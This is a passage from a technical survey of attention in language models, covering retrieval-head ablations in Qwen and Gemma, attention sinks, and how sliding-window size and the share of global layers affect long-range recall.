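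$$T(q_k, S_k) = \sum_{s \in S_k} A(q_k, s).$$

The score ranges from 0 to 1, and 0.8 means that 80% of the head's attention falls on the record the model needs next. This time the researchers selected 128 heads in Qwen and 6 in Gemma. In ten test cases per model, they removed these heads starting at a chosen item and continuing through the rest of the answer.

Removing the selected heads raised the failure rate for the next item by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma. Removing random heads from the same layers raised it by 10 points in Qwen and 6.7 in Gemma.

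The number of heads removed is more telling. Qwen still got the next item right in at least nine cases out of ten after the researchers removed 64 selected heads. In Gemma, removing one head, L29H4, reduced correct answers for the next item from eight cases out of ten to one, and for the total from all ten to one. This head was also one of the six that the researchers selected for the direct mode.

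Gemma's layer schedule may explain this. When the researchers removed small groups of heads from Qwen, some heads in later layers paid more attention to the right record, which may have made up for the loss. Qwen has 352 global heads above layer 24 that could do this. Above layer 29, Gemma-4-E4B has only two global layers, 35 and 41, with 16 heads between them that could make up for a missing direct read. A model with few global layers may therefore be easier to disrupt by removing one head.

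This account is plausible, but ten cases is a small sample, and the researchers warn against using the number of selected heads to compare how concentrated the two circuits are. The models also wrote their lists in different formats. The ablation lasted for the rest of the answer, so it could also have damaged later steps. Ablating random heads under these conditions raised Gemma's failure rate for the total by 56.7 points, which suggests that the model depends heavily on its few global layers even when the removed heads are not the best retrievers.

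Once the model has written the list, the final count also depends mainly on the list rather than the original records. When Shan and colleagues erased Gemma's internal states at the original records but kept the finished list, accuracy stayed at 70%. When they instead erased the states at the list, accuracy fell to 15%. In a related test with a fixed list format, each item took 11 to 21 tokens, so a list of ten items would fit inside the 512-token window. Local heads could then do the final count from the list alone, and the global layers would be needed only to find the record for each item.

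These lookups become less reliable as texts grow. With five records in 1,000 tokens, Gemma-4-E4B counted correctly 36.7% of the time when answering directly and 100% in thinking mode. At 20,000 tokens, the figures were 33.3% and 43.3%. If each of the five lookups failed independently, a 43.3% success rate would mean that about 15% of lookups failed. Other errors, such as listing a record twice, would lower that estimate.

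### When the records themselves stop mattering

Attention scores and ablations show which heads read from the answer position. Activation patching shows how deep in the stack a record's own tokens still matter. Shan and colleagues replaced every record with ordinary text of the same length. One layer at a time, they then copied the states after that layer at the record tokens from the original run into the altered one, and measured how much closer the model's count came to the correct one. They also copied states from the altered run into the original.

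After layer 0, these copies changed the counting error by 47% to 50% of the true count. The effect fell below 5% after layer 22 in Qwen and layer 17 in Gemma (layers 23 and 18 in the researchers' numbering).

Part of this decline is inevitable in Gemma-4-E4B. Because the model reuses keys and values, copying a record's state after any layer past 22 cannot change the answer. In another experiment, on the states that track progress through the list, Shan and colleagues therefore chose only from Gemma's layers 0 to 21, so that a change could still enter both the local and the global keys and values.

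But the measured drop comes five layers before that limit, so reuse cannot be its direct cause. Copying a record's states after layers 18 to 22 still determines every key and value that the heads in layers 29 and 35 can read at that record, yet its effect on the count was less than 5% in both directions. Removing six of these heads, however, changed the count by 24.7%.

The most likely explanation is that the information has spread beyond the records. By layer 17, local heads may have copied it to the tokens that follow each record, which the experimenters left unchanged. Heads in global layers 5, 11 and 17 may also have carried it farther along the text. The heads in layers 29 and 35 could then get much of what they need from tokens outside the records. In that case, a plot of attention to the records would show only part of the route.

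Shan and colleagues provide some indirect support for this. They could estimate a record's running number (first, second, third and so on) from the state at its last token in layer 12, with an R² of 0.827 on new prompts. Ten records in 10,000 tokens are about 1,000 tokens apart on average, twice the local window. To continue the count from the previous record, the model would typically need either global attention in layer 5 or 11 or at least two local attention steps. But the running number also rises with position in the text, so the estimate may reflect position rather than counting.

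The two experiments also measured different things. The ablation used prompts with one to five records and measured the number the model wrote, while the patching used one to ten records and measured an average over the probabilities of ten possible answers. Gemma is poor at counting without thinking, especially with many records, which may make small effects hard to detect. The early decline also occurs in Qwen, which is not interleaved. Copying a record's states after layer 22 had little effect there, although many of the strongest heads are in layers 23 to 28. Copying some of the tokens that follow each record along with it would show whether the information had moved to those tokens.

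### How much full-range attention does a model need?

Attention heads in an all-global model can still attend mostly to nearby text. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, used this to speed up a trained model. They placed the same passage at the beginning and end of a long document and measured how strongly each head attended from the later copy to the earlier one. In two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, they kept full range for the 15% of heads that scored highest and gave the rest a window of 8,192 tokens plus the first four tokens of the text. They report that after about 600 steps of further training, the models were nearly as accurate on long-context and reasoning benchmarks as with full attention.

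A schedule of five local layers to one global layer gives about 17% of heads full range, which is close to Zhou and colleagues' 15% but does not show that the schedule is enough. Zhou and colleagues chose their heads after training, wherever they had developed. The developers of Gemma fix the positions of global heads before training, so any retrieval that would otherwise develop in layers 24 to 28 has to develop in other layers or rely on local heads and relays. Zhou and colleagues' window is also eight to sixteen times as wide as those in Gemma 4, and their selection test favours heads that match repeated text over heads that match a question to its answer.

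### Hybrid models without their attention layers

Hybrid models offer another test of whether retrieval needs attention. They combine attention layers with recurrent or state-space layers, which pass a fixed-size summary of the text from each token to the next. In principle, this summary can carry a fact over any distance without attention to the token where the fact appeared. If it did so in practice, the model would still retrieve some facts after its attention layers were removed.

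Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, tested retrieval in three models. Google's RecurrentGemma 2B and 9B repeat two recurrent layers followed by one attention layer whose window is 2,048 tokens. AI21's Jamba-Mini-1.6 has one global attention layer in every eight. The needle tests used ten text lengths, up to 4,096 tokens, and ten needle positions.

All three models scored 0% when attention was switched off while they wrote their answers. Repeating the whole text and the question, which can help recurrent models recall facts, did not restore any retrieval. Jamba has 32 heads in each attention layer, and it still retrieved almost perfectly with only about 15% of them left, chosen for having the most concentrated attention.

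Removing all of Jamba's attention hurt more than retrieval. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell by about 42 points, compared with 6 points when it kept 15% of its attention heads. It lost only 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks, so it could still handle language. But the MMLU drop suggests that attention in Jamba does more than retrieve.

A further experiment on RecurrentGemma 2B distinguishes reading the prompt from writing the answer. Michalak and Abreu changed the attention weights separately in each phase:

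| While reading the prompt | While writing the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 50.3% |
| no attention | normal | 68.8% |
| normal | attention to the needle removed | 3.7% |
| normal | attention only to the needle | 85.7% |

The model didn't need attention while reading the prompt, but it had to attend to the needle while answering. If other tokens had stored the fact in a usable form as the model read the text, removing attention to the needle afterwards should have left a score above 3.7%. In this model, at these distances, nearly all retrieval came directly from the needle. The percentages are average ratings relative to the maximum, on an uneven scale, so they are not shares of correct answers.

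RecurrentGemma's attention has a window, so on the longer prompts it couldn't attend directly to some needles. Information from those needles could only arrive through a relay of local attention or through the recurrent summary. Michalak and Abreu's overall scores combine needles inside and outside the window, so they don't show whether either route worked. The low score without attention to the needle is evidence against both, but it comes from a model with 2 billion parameters. DeLise and Cromelin's smallest models also failed to carry a code past their window, while Mistral 7B and Muse Glimmer succeeded, so the result may not hold for larger models.

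## What do local heads attend to when the start of the text is out of reach?

A retrieval head has nothing to retrieve at most positions in a text. At an ordinary "the" on page 30 of a contract, a head that looks up sums of money finds no match, but the softmax still makes its attention weights sum to 1. In models with only global layers, such a head usually puts most of its weight on an *attention sink*, often the first token, which adds almost nothing to the head's output. Heads in a local layer can't attend to the first token once it is more than W − 1 positions back, so they have to put that weight on tokens inside the window.

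### Why heads need a sink

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average over a 64-token text. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens, so the meaning of the first token hardly matters. Mistral 7B reached 97%, but 64 tokens fit inside its window, so the figure doesn't show what its local layers do on long texts.

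A head that puts 90% of its attention on the first token writes very little to the residual stream, because that token's value vector is much shorter than average. The token's key is also short, but it still gets a high attention score because it lies at a small angle to other tokens' queries. The first token's position also makes it suitable for this. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes, every later token can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself, so attention never brings it anything from other tokens.

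*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) tested the role of the softmax in a model with one layer and one head. The task required the model to act only at a trigger token. With softmax, the head put nearly all its attention on the first token at every other position. When the researchers replaced the softmax with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, the model did about as well and put almost no attention on the first token. Gu and colleagues found that sinks also did not form in language models of up to a billion parameters that used sigmoid attention without normalisation.

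*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that sinks are useful because they keep a model from over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the vectors of different tokens too similar. The two explanations are compatible, since a head that attends to a token with a tiny value vector mixes very little.

### Taking the sink away from a model trained with full attention

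In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran Llama 2 13B on a 65,000-token book. When they kept only the latest 1,024 cache entries, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position matters far more than their content.

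The damage follows from the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to 1. If a head gives 80% of its weight to the sink and the sink disappears, the weights on all other tokens grow fivefold. The head had been writing almost nothing, and it now writes five times as much content from tokens that matched its query poorly.

Other models suffered very different amounts of damage:

| Model | Cache size | Perplexity, latest tokens only | Perplexity, first four tokens kept |
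|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 3,360 | 9.6 |
| MPT-7B | 2,048 | 460 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 2,048 | 21.6 | 12.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 2,048 | 17.9 | 12.1 |

Keeping the sinks stabilises a model but doesn't restore its access to the rest of the text. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* restricted full-attention models to a window of 64 positions, four of them reserved for the first tokens. The models kept about 99% of their average score on six multiple-choice benchmarks. But on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that require written working, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 75.6% to 0%, and it reached only 41.7% with a window of 512.

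Xiao and colleagues also trained 160-million-parameter models from scratch, one of them with the same learned placeholder token at the start of every training text. With only that token kept in the cache, this model had a perplexity of 18.01, about the same as the ordinary model with four initial tokens kept (18.05). With no initial tokens kept, perplexity rose to 1,235 for the placeholder model and 27.87 for the ordinary one. Training with a dedicated sink therefore made the model depend on it more heavily than the ordinary model depended on its initial tokens.

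### Where sinks go in models trained with a window

Local layers trained on long texts cannot rely on the first token in the same way, because most queries never see it. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained two-layer networks with windows of 5, 9 and 13 positions. Sinks tended to form on the first token of the text when the window was larger, as one would expect if a token must be visible to many queries to become a sink.

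Transformer-XL, an older design that processes text in segments, has sinks on punctuation and other special tokens instead. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to its training in blocks. Punctuation is a convenient substitute for the start of the text because almost any window contains some. These cases are only suggestive, because the networks in the first study were tiny and Transformer-XL differs from Gemma in much more than its attention range.

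### Gemma 4 and the image that fills the window

Vision-language models provide a more direct test. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tests ten of them, including three sizes of Gemma 4, on V*, a set of questions about small details in large images. The prompt begins with text, followed by the image and then the question. In Gemma 4's global layers, the question tokens give 10% to 22% of their attention to one marker near the start of the prompt, and no image token takes a large share.

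In the local layers, a few image tokens act as attention sinks in place of the start of the text. Zhang and colleagues counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times an even share of the attention on the image and lay outside the object in question. In layer 43 of Gemma 4 12B, a local layer, between four and five sinks per image received 63% of the attention on the image.

To test whether the window caused this, the researchers ran the same 100 pictures at two sizes. At the released setting of up to 1,120 tokens, an image took up about 1,080 tokens and pushed the opening text out of the window for every question token. With a limit of 280, an image took up 261 tokens and the whole prompt fitted inside the window. The table shows how the question tokens' attention in the local layers was divided, averaged over heads, layers and pictures. The last column is the remainder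 after the other two shares.

| Model | Image tokens | Text before the image | Image | Strongest single image token | Text after the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1,080 | 0% | 55% | 21% | 45% |
| E2B | 261 | 38% | 19% | 7% | 43% |
| E4B | 1,080 | 0% | 51% | 16% | 49% |
| E4B | 261 | 37% | 16% | 3% | 47% |
| 12B | 1,080 | 0% | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| 12B | 261 | 49% | 14% | 3% | 37% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the image tokens receive attention that would go to the opening text if the question could reach it. The attention shares support this conclusion. The text after the image kept nearly the same share at both sizes, so almost all the attention the opening text gained came from the image.

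They also describe the image sinks as substitutes for the marker that acts as the sink in the global layers. The evidence for this is weaker, because when the marker came back into view, it regained little attention, and the attention spread over the opening text as a whole.

The smaller setting also makes the picture coarser, as the researchers acknowledge. In E2B and E4B, which have 512-token windows, it also lets a question token attend to the whole image, compared with less than half at the larger size. The 12B model gives the cleanest of the three comparisons because its 1,024-token window covers nearly the whole image at both sizes. It also has the largest shift. Keeping the large image and changing the local mask so that question tokens can also attend to the opening text would remove these confounds.

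Unlike the first token in Llama, these image tokens have value vectors of ordinary length. In the four full-attention models with image sinks, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention output, measured by vector length. In Gemma 4, their contribution was 1 to 1.2 times as long as the whole output, which is possible because other contributions partly cancel it. Subtracting it left an output that was nearly orthogonal to the original in E2B (cosine similarity 0.02) and still pointed in a clearly different direction in 12B (0.67). When local heads use these tokens as sinks, they therefore write the tokens' content into the residual stream as a side effect.

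How much that content affects the answers remains unclear. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the sinks by editing their keys. This worked in the four full-attention models, where the attention went back to the text and accuracy changed by at most three points. In Gemma 4 12B, the strongest image token's share of the attention on the image fell only from 15% to 13%, so the edit doesn't show how the model would behave without these sinks.

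### Sinks built into the attention layer

Developers can avoid the problem by giving each head a place to put unused attention that never leaves the window. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which alternate local layers with a 128-token window and global layers, do this with one learned number per head. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes it as a bias in the denominator of the softmax. If s_ij is the score of query i against key j and b is the learned number, the weight is

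$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{\ell} e^{s_{i\ell}}},$$

where the sum runs over all the tokens the head can see. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) treats the extra term as a virtual key that absorbs attention and adds nothing to the output.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this multiplies the ordinary softmax weights by a single factor, Z/(Z + e^b), where Z is the sum of e^score over the real tokens. If b is 6 and a local head sees 128 tokens that all score 0, Z is 128 and the head writes only 24% of what it otherwise would. If one of those tokens scores 8 instead, the factor rises to 89%. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) criticises the design because b is the same for every input, which limits how finely a head can adjust.

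Xiaomi adopted the same mechanism for MiMo-V2-Flash. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that learned sinks dramatically improve models that mix local and global layers, enough to match or beat baselines with only global layers. It presents this as an empirical observation, without establishing the cause.

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a learned sink like the one in gpt-oss and left it out, partly because the first token remained the main sink in several heads. That design selects which parts of the text to attend to, and it can still select the beginning. A local layer can't do this once the beginning falls outside its window, so its heads have more reason to use a learned sink.

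With a learned sink, the weights on real tokens in each row of an attention map sum to less than 1, and the sink gets the rest. Software that rescales these weights to sum to 1 makes a head that puts nearly all its weight on the sink look fully active. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of real tokens within a row, because it multiplies all their weights by the same factor.

Learned sinks don't remove the first-token sink everywhere. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds that the strength of the first-token sink in gpt-oss 20B rises and falls from layer to layer, and suggests that the alternating windows cause this. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) therefore measures the sink only at global layers. Once the first token leaves the window, a local head's weight on it must be zero, so a zero there doesn't show that the model has stopped using a sink.

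Gu and colleagues found that sinks vanish in Llama and Mistral models when one token repeats throughout the text, but Fu, Song and colleagues found that gpt-oss keeps its sink on such text. The formula offers an explanation. An ordinary softmax averages identical values to the same result however many there are, so every position stays alike. With a learned sink, the factor in the formula grows with the number of tokens in view, from 0.25% at the first token to 24% at the 128th in the example above, so the model can tell early positions from later ones.

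### Could a substitute sink relay information?

The first token can't relay anything from the text, because its state doesn't depend on the tokens after it. A substitute sink further along attends to the tokens before it, and many later tokens attend to it, so it could carry information from one window to the next. A relay over 20,000 tokens would need a chain of such sinks, each attending to the one before.

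Concentrated attention would help carry information over long distances, since relayed information fades quickly when heads average evenly over the window. In the local layers of Gemma 4 12B, the most attended image token received 10% of the question's attention, about 100 times an even share of the window. Its value vector is of ordinary size, so later tokens do receive its content.

A token may attract attention only because a head has nothing more useful to attend to. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) contrasts this account, in which an attention sink is an empty position, with one in which the model stores information at the sink to use later. Both accounts come from earlier studies and predict the same attention pattern, so an attention map can't be used to distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues measured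 how much image sinks add to the output, but not whether any of that content came from other tokens.

Activation patching could settle whether image sinks relay facts from the opening text. An experimenter would run Gemma 4 on two prompts that differ in one fact in the opening text, with a large image between that fact and the question. In the global layers, they would block attention from later tokens to the opening text. If the sinks relay the fact, copying their states from one run into the other should switch the answer, and copying the states of the same number of ordinary image tokens should have much less effect. A text version, with punctuation in place of image tokens, would also work on gpt-oss. Its learned sinks have no position and no value, so they can't carry a fact, and its local heads have less need to attend to tokens that could.

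## How do the training window and the share of global layers affect long-range memory?

Sinks, relays and retrieval heads all form during training, so the window and the share of global layers, which developers choose before training, can both affect what a model learns to do over long distances. Google's published tests of both settings for its Gemma models measured perplexity, which hardly changes when a model loses a distant fact. Later studies trained matched models and tested recall directly.

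### Google's own tests

The Gemma Team trained Gemma 2 9B with a local window of 4,096 tokens, then shrank the window and measured perplexity on validation text. The reported values are 1.63 for the original window, 1.63 for 2,048 tokens and 1.64 for 1,024. These may be losses in nats, since *Gemma 2* also reports perplexities of 15 to 23 for models of up to 1 billion parameters. The Gemma Team suggests using a smaller window to run the model slightly faster.

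A rise of 0.01 could still accompany much worse long-range memory. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on something far back, and the model's probability for that token falls from nearly 1 to 1 in 400. The loss on that token rises by 6 nats, but the average over all tokens rises by only 0.006. The test also left Gemma 2's global layers unchanged. These are half of the model's layers, so they could still retrieve much of what the local layers missed.

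The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* compares schedules with up to seven local layers per global layer and describes the effect on perplexity as minimal. In 2-billion-parameter models with one or three local layers per global layer, the window could also shrink a lot without affecting perplexity. The report plots both results as curves and doesn't list the values. These tests support Gemma 3's schedule of five local layers per global layer for average prediction, but they don't measure how well the models recall distant facts.

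The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* warns that very small windows or very few global layers can substantially hurt performance, especially on long texts, and cites the Gemma 3 report. But the ablations in the Gemma 3 report show almost no harm, and they measure only perplexity.

Even a real difference in loss may have nothing to do with distant text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes models that keep updating their weights as they read. The updates lowered the loss by 0.018 even when the window covered the whole 8,000-token training text, so the gain cannot have come from remembering text outside the window. The advantage over a plain sliding-window model also hardly changed with window size.

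### Short windows and recurrent layers

In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) tested recall in SWAX, which alternates sliding-window attention layers with xLSTM layers. The xLSTM layers are recurrent and keep a summary of the text in a matrix. SWAX has no global attention layers, so only the xLSTM layers have unlimited range.

They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers on 150 billion tokens, in sequences of 16,000 tokens, with windows of 128, 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. They then ran RULER's needle tests on texts of up to 131,000 tokens, without further training on long-text tasks.

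The model with a window of 128 had the best average recall, about 34%, compared with about 18% for the model with a window of 2,048. Both figures are calculated from the 16-point gap and the ratio that the paper reports. On the simplest test, a single needle in 131,000 tokens, models with shorter windows found the needle about 30% of the time, while the model with a window of 2,048 almost never did.

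The model with the longest window had the best perplexity of the five (2.523), and the model with the shortest had the worst (2.551), even though the shortest-window model was better at finding the distant needle. A developer who chose the window by perplexity would have picked the model that nearly always missed the needle. The shortest-window model did do worse on ordinary tasks, averaging 39.8% on 12 short benchmarks, compared with 40.9% for the longest.

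### Why a long window might leave less to learn

Cabannes and colleagues propose that a long local window leaves the long-range xLSTM layers with too little training signal. With a 2,048-token window, local heads can attend directly to any information within that range, and attention retrieves it more precisely than a recurrent layer like xLSTM. Once the local heads get a prediction right, little error remains to train the xLSTM layers. Only the rare examples that depend on older text train those layers to carry information further. A 128-token window leaves them many more examples to learn from.

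The distances that Oskin measured for useful copying in Mistral 7B suggest that a window of 128 tokens would leave up to about half of the copying lookups to the long-range layers, while a window of 1,024 would leave fewer than one in ten.

To test their explanation, Cabannes and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with sliding-window attention in every layer and a window of 2,048. It performed much like the SWAX model with the same window, so the xLSTM layers seem to have added little to recall. With a window of 128, the two designs performed differently. Similar scores don't prove that two models use the same mechanism, since a pure sliding-window model can also relay some information, as Mistral 7B and Muse Glimmer did with a rolling cache.

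The reach formula also supports this explanation. Twelve of the 24 layers in SWAX are local, so with a window of 2,048 they can carry information at most 12 × 2,047 = 24,564 positions. Any needle farther back has to come through the xLSTM layers. The near-zero score at 131,000 tokens therefore means that these layers had not learned to deliver it, although the same kind of layer did in the models with shorter windows.

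This is still an inference from test scores. Cabannes and colleagues did not measure how much training signal each kind of layer received.

### Changing the window at random during training

If the problem is what the long-range layers learn, a model should be able to keep its long window as long as it sometimes trains with a shorter one. Cabannes and colleagues set the window to 128 or 2,048 at random for each batch of training text. They used 128 half the time for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and three quarters of the time for a 7-billion-parameter one. They used only 2,048 for the last 10% of training and for testing.

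| Parameters | Training window | Perplexity | Average on short tasks | Average on needle tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 128 | 2.551 | 39.8% | about 34% |
| 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 2.523 | 40.9% | about 18% |
| 1.4 billion | random | 2.502 | 40.8% | 34.6% |
| 7 billion | 128 | 2.291 | 48.8% | 34.8% |
| 7 billion | 2,048 | 2.283 | 49.3% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | random | 2.272 | 49.5% | 37.9% |

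The models trained with random windows recalled at least as much as those trained with a short window, and did about as well on short tasks as those trained with a long one. They used the 2,048 window during the tests, so the harm to recall comes from always training with that window, not from having it at test time.

The effect is weaker in the larger, 7-billion-parameter models, where the gap between the two fixed windows shrinks from 16 points to 5. When these models were tested with several needles under different keys, the long window did slightly better (12.3% against 10.0%). The best hybrid also had almost no advantage over a 7-billion-parameter model made only of xLSTM layers, which averaged 37.2% on the needle tests. Two model sizes aren't enough to tell whether the effect would disappear at larger scales.

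Short windows have the clearest advantage in finding needles. On BABILong, where the model has to combine facts scattered through a long text, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 7.3% with the long window, 4.7% with the short one and 9.4% with random windows. Cabannes and colleagues also replaced xLSTM with another recurrent design, Gated DeltaNet. It scored higher with the short window on a needle test (40.6% against 28.8%), but higher with the long window on BABILong (9.0% against 3.7%) and on LongBench, a collection of realistic long-document tasks (11.4% against 9.1%). The BABILong and LongBench scores are so low that small differences mean little.

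### The same question with global attention layers

This result may not carry over to models like Gemma. A global head can attend to a token 10,000 positions back as precisely as to a nearby one, so it doesn't have the recurrent layer's disadvantage. It may also learn from nearby examples to match content, then do so at any distance. But if local heads already handle the nearby examples, the global heads may get too little training even on those.

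Cabannes and colleagues tested this with 1.4-billion-parameter models that alternate sliding-window and full-attention layers. Larger training windows again lowered average accuracy on the needle tests, which used texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. If these models, like the others, were trained on 16,000-token sequences, a long training window hurts recall even on texts no longer than those in training. This is the most relevant result for Gemma, but the paper gives it only a short passage and one plot.

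*Interleaved Head Attention* (Duvvuri, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) tests a new attention design against baselines that include two ordinary 2.4-billion-parameter models with different shares of global layers. One has only global layers, and the other has four local layers with a 512-token window for each global layer. The two models have the same number of layers and were trained with the same data and training budget, first on 8,192-token texts and then on 64,000-token texts.

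The mostly local model scored 40.6% on RULER, and the all-global model scored 35.0%. A model can therefore use local attention in about four fifths of its layers without recalling less. It may even recall more, but each model was trained only once. The all-global model did better at reasoning after both models trained on worked solutions. It solved 29.5% of the GSM8K maths problems in single attempts, and the mostly local model solved 26.5%.

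A model can find a fact hidden in a long text (a "needle") with very few long-range layers. In *INTRA*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) adapted Llama 3.1 8B so that only four of its 32 layers covered the whole text, and those four attended only to every second block of 256 tokens. The other 28 layers had a window of 575 tokens plus 64 sink tokens at the start. After about eight GPU-hours of further training, the model averaged 0.923 out of 1 on needle tests of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. A version of Qwen3-8B with five such layers out of 36 scored 0.912, compared with 1.000 for full attention.

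These scores may somewhat overstate how well the design works, because the model received the correct earlier answer tokens when it predicted each next one. Xia and colleagues also restrict attention only while the model reads the prompt and restore full attention while it writes, whereas Gemma's local layers keep their window throughout. Both models had learned to retrieve with full attention before the adaptation. The experiment therefore shows how few long-range layers a trained model can manage with, but not how well a model would learn to retrieve if it had so few from the start.

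### How small can the window be?

Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *RATTENTION*, looked for the smallest workable window in Apple-trained models with 3 and 12 billion parameters. Their sliding-window models all had three local layers for each global layer, and the researchers left finding the best ratio to future work. Models with plain sliding windows lost some accuracy on general benchmarks. With 8,192-token training texts, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 52.4% on MMLU with only global layers, 50.8% with a window of 4,096 and 48.6% with a window of 2,048.

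The 3-billion-parameter models with windows of 2,048, 1,024 and 512 tokens scored 29.5%, 32.9% and 28.0% on GSM8K. The middle window did best for no apparent reason, so differences of this size may be partly chance.

Wang and colleagues then added a memory for the tokens outside the window. Each local layer also runs linear attention, which drops the softmax so that the layer can add up past keys and values in a matrix of fixed size, S. If φ is a simple transformation of queries and keys, the update and the additional output at position t are

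$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)^{\top} v_t, \qquad o_t = \phi(q_t)\, S_{t-W}.$$

With W = 4, the local attention at position 10 covers positions 7 to 10, and S₆ covers everything up to position 6, so each earlier token is in exactly one of the two. The memory reuses the layer's queries, keys and values, so it needs no extra attention weights.

The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on texts of 4,096 tokens and then tested them on RULER, at that length and beyond:

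| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only global layers | 80.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Three to one, window 2,048 | 73.5% | 6.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Three to one, window 1,024, with memory | 73.9% | 53.9% | 40.0% | 20.8% |
| Three to one, window 512, with memory | 80.8% | 66.3% | 50.8% | 29.6% |

The first two rows show that global layers alone don't guarantee recall beyond the training length. A quarter of the second model's layers are global, and those layers don't use the rotary encoding that could have made longer distances unfamiliar. The model still failed almost completely at twice its training length.

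In the last two rows, the smaller window does better at every length. Wang and colleagues believe a smaller window puts more pressure on the local layers to learn from text outside it, which is close to Cabannes and colleagues' explanation. In a 4,096-token text, about 77% of query-key pairs are outside a window of 512 and 56% are outside a window of 1,024, so the memory has more to learn from with the smaller window. The test doesn't include a plain sliding window of 512, so it can't show whether the global layers would also benefit from the smaller window.

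### Adding linear attention after training

Linear memory looks much worse in *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, which compares the local attention mask with methods that convert a trained model to linear attention. One of these, LoLCATs, combines linear attention with a local window and retrains the model on 40 million tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B, 4,000-token texts and a 512-token window, it scored 5.8% to 16.6% on the three needle tests. Without retraining, the same model with only a window and four sink tokens scored 19.0% to 23.0%. Liger-GLA, a method similar to LoLCATs, scored zero on all three tests.

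These results don't really conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, whose models had linear memory from the start and trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. A model that has always had global attention has not been trained to store facts in a fixed-size matrix, and 40 million tokens are evidently too few for it to learn how. More retraining seems to help on some benchmarks. QRWKV7, a linear version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that trained on about 600 million tokens, scored 48.4% on BABILong at 8,000 tokens, compared with 43.6% for the window of 512. On RULER, it scored 10.9%, compared with 22.7% for the window.

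### Where the results agree

| Study | Parameters | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma 2* | 9 billion | window cut from 4,096 to 1,024 after training | perplexity | almost no change |
| *Gemma 3 Technical Report* | 2 billion in the window test | up to seven local layers per global layer, smaller windows | perplexity | almost no change |
| Cabannes and colleagues | 1.4 and 7 billion | windows of 128 to 2,048, with xLSTM layers | needle tests | short windows better, smaller gap at 7 billion |
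| Cabannes and colleagues | 1.4 billion | different windows, with global layers | needle tests | short windows better |
| Duvvuri and colleagues | 2.4 billion | four to one with window 512, against all global | RULER | 40.6% against 35.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 billion | three to one with window 2,048, against all global | RULER at 4,000 tokens | 73.5% against 80.4% |
| Xia and colleagues | 8 billion | four long-range layers of 32, added after training | needle tests | 0.923 |

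The two comparisons with all-global models disagree, but their windows covered very different shares of the training text. Wang and colleagues' window of 2,048 tokens covered half of each 4,096-token text, so the global layers had few long-range examples to learn from. Duvvuri and colleagues' window of 512 covered a sixteenth of the text, and less than a hundredth in later training on 64,000 tokens. Under Cabannes and colleagues' account, Duvvuri and colleagues' model would be expected to do better, as it did. However, this explanation was applied after the results were known, and nobody trained matched models to test it.

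By the same account, Gemma 2 has an unfavourable combination, since its window is half its maximum length of 8,192 tokens. Gemma 3's window is a thirty-second of its main training length. If this matters in practice, moving from Gemma 2's design to Gemma 3's could have improved long-range recall as well as saving memory, and Google's perplexity tests would not have detected the improvement in recall.

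All the studies that trained models from scratch and measured recall used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the smallest models showed the clearest effects. The models in these studies were also trained on far less text. Cabannes and colleagues used 150 billion tokens, while Gemma 3 27B was trained on 14 trillion. Even if a long window leaves the global layers only a few examples to learn from, 14 trillion tokens might contain enough of them. None of the studies compares recall across several ratios of local to global layers, so there is no good evidence on whether the limit is three, five or seven local layers per global layer.

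### What this implies for circuits

If Cabannes and colleagues are right, the window also influences which layers hold the circuits for copying and retrieval. In a model with a window of 128, any head that matches a name repeated 500 tokens later must be in a global layer, and the same head can also match a repeat 50,000 tokens later. With a window of 4,096, a local head can match the repeat at 500 tokens, so training puts less pressure on global layers to develop a strong head for it. Long-range functions should therefore be more concentrated in the global layers of models with short windows.

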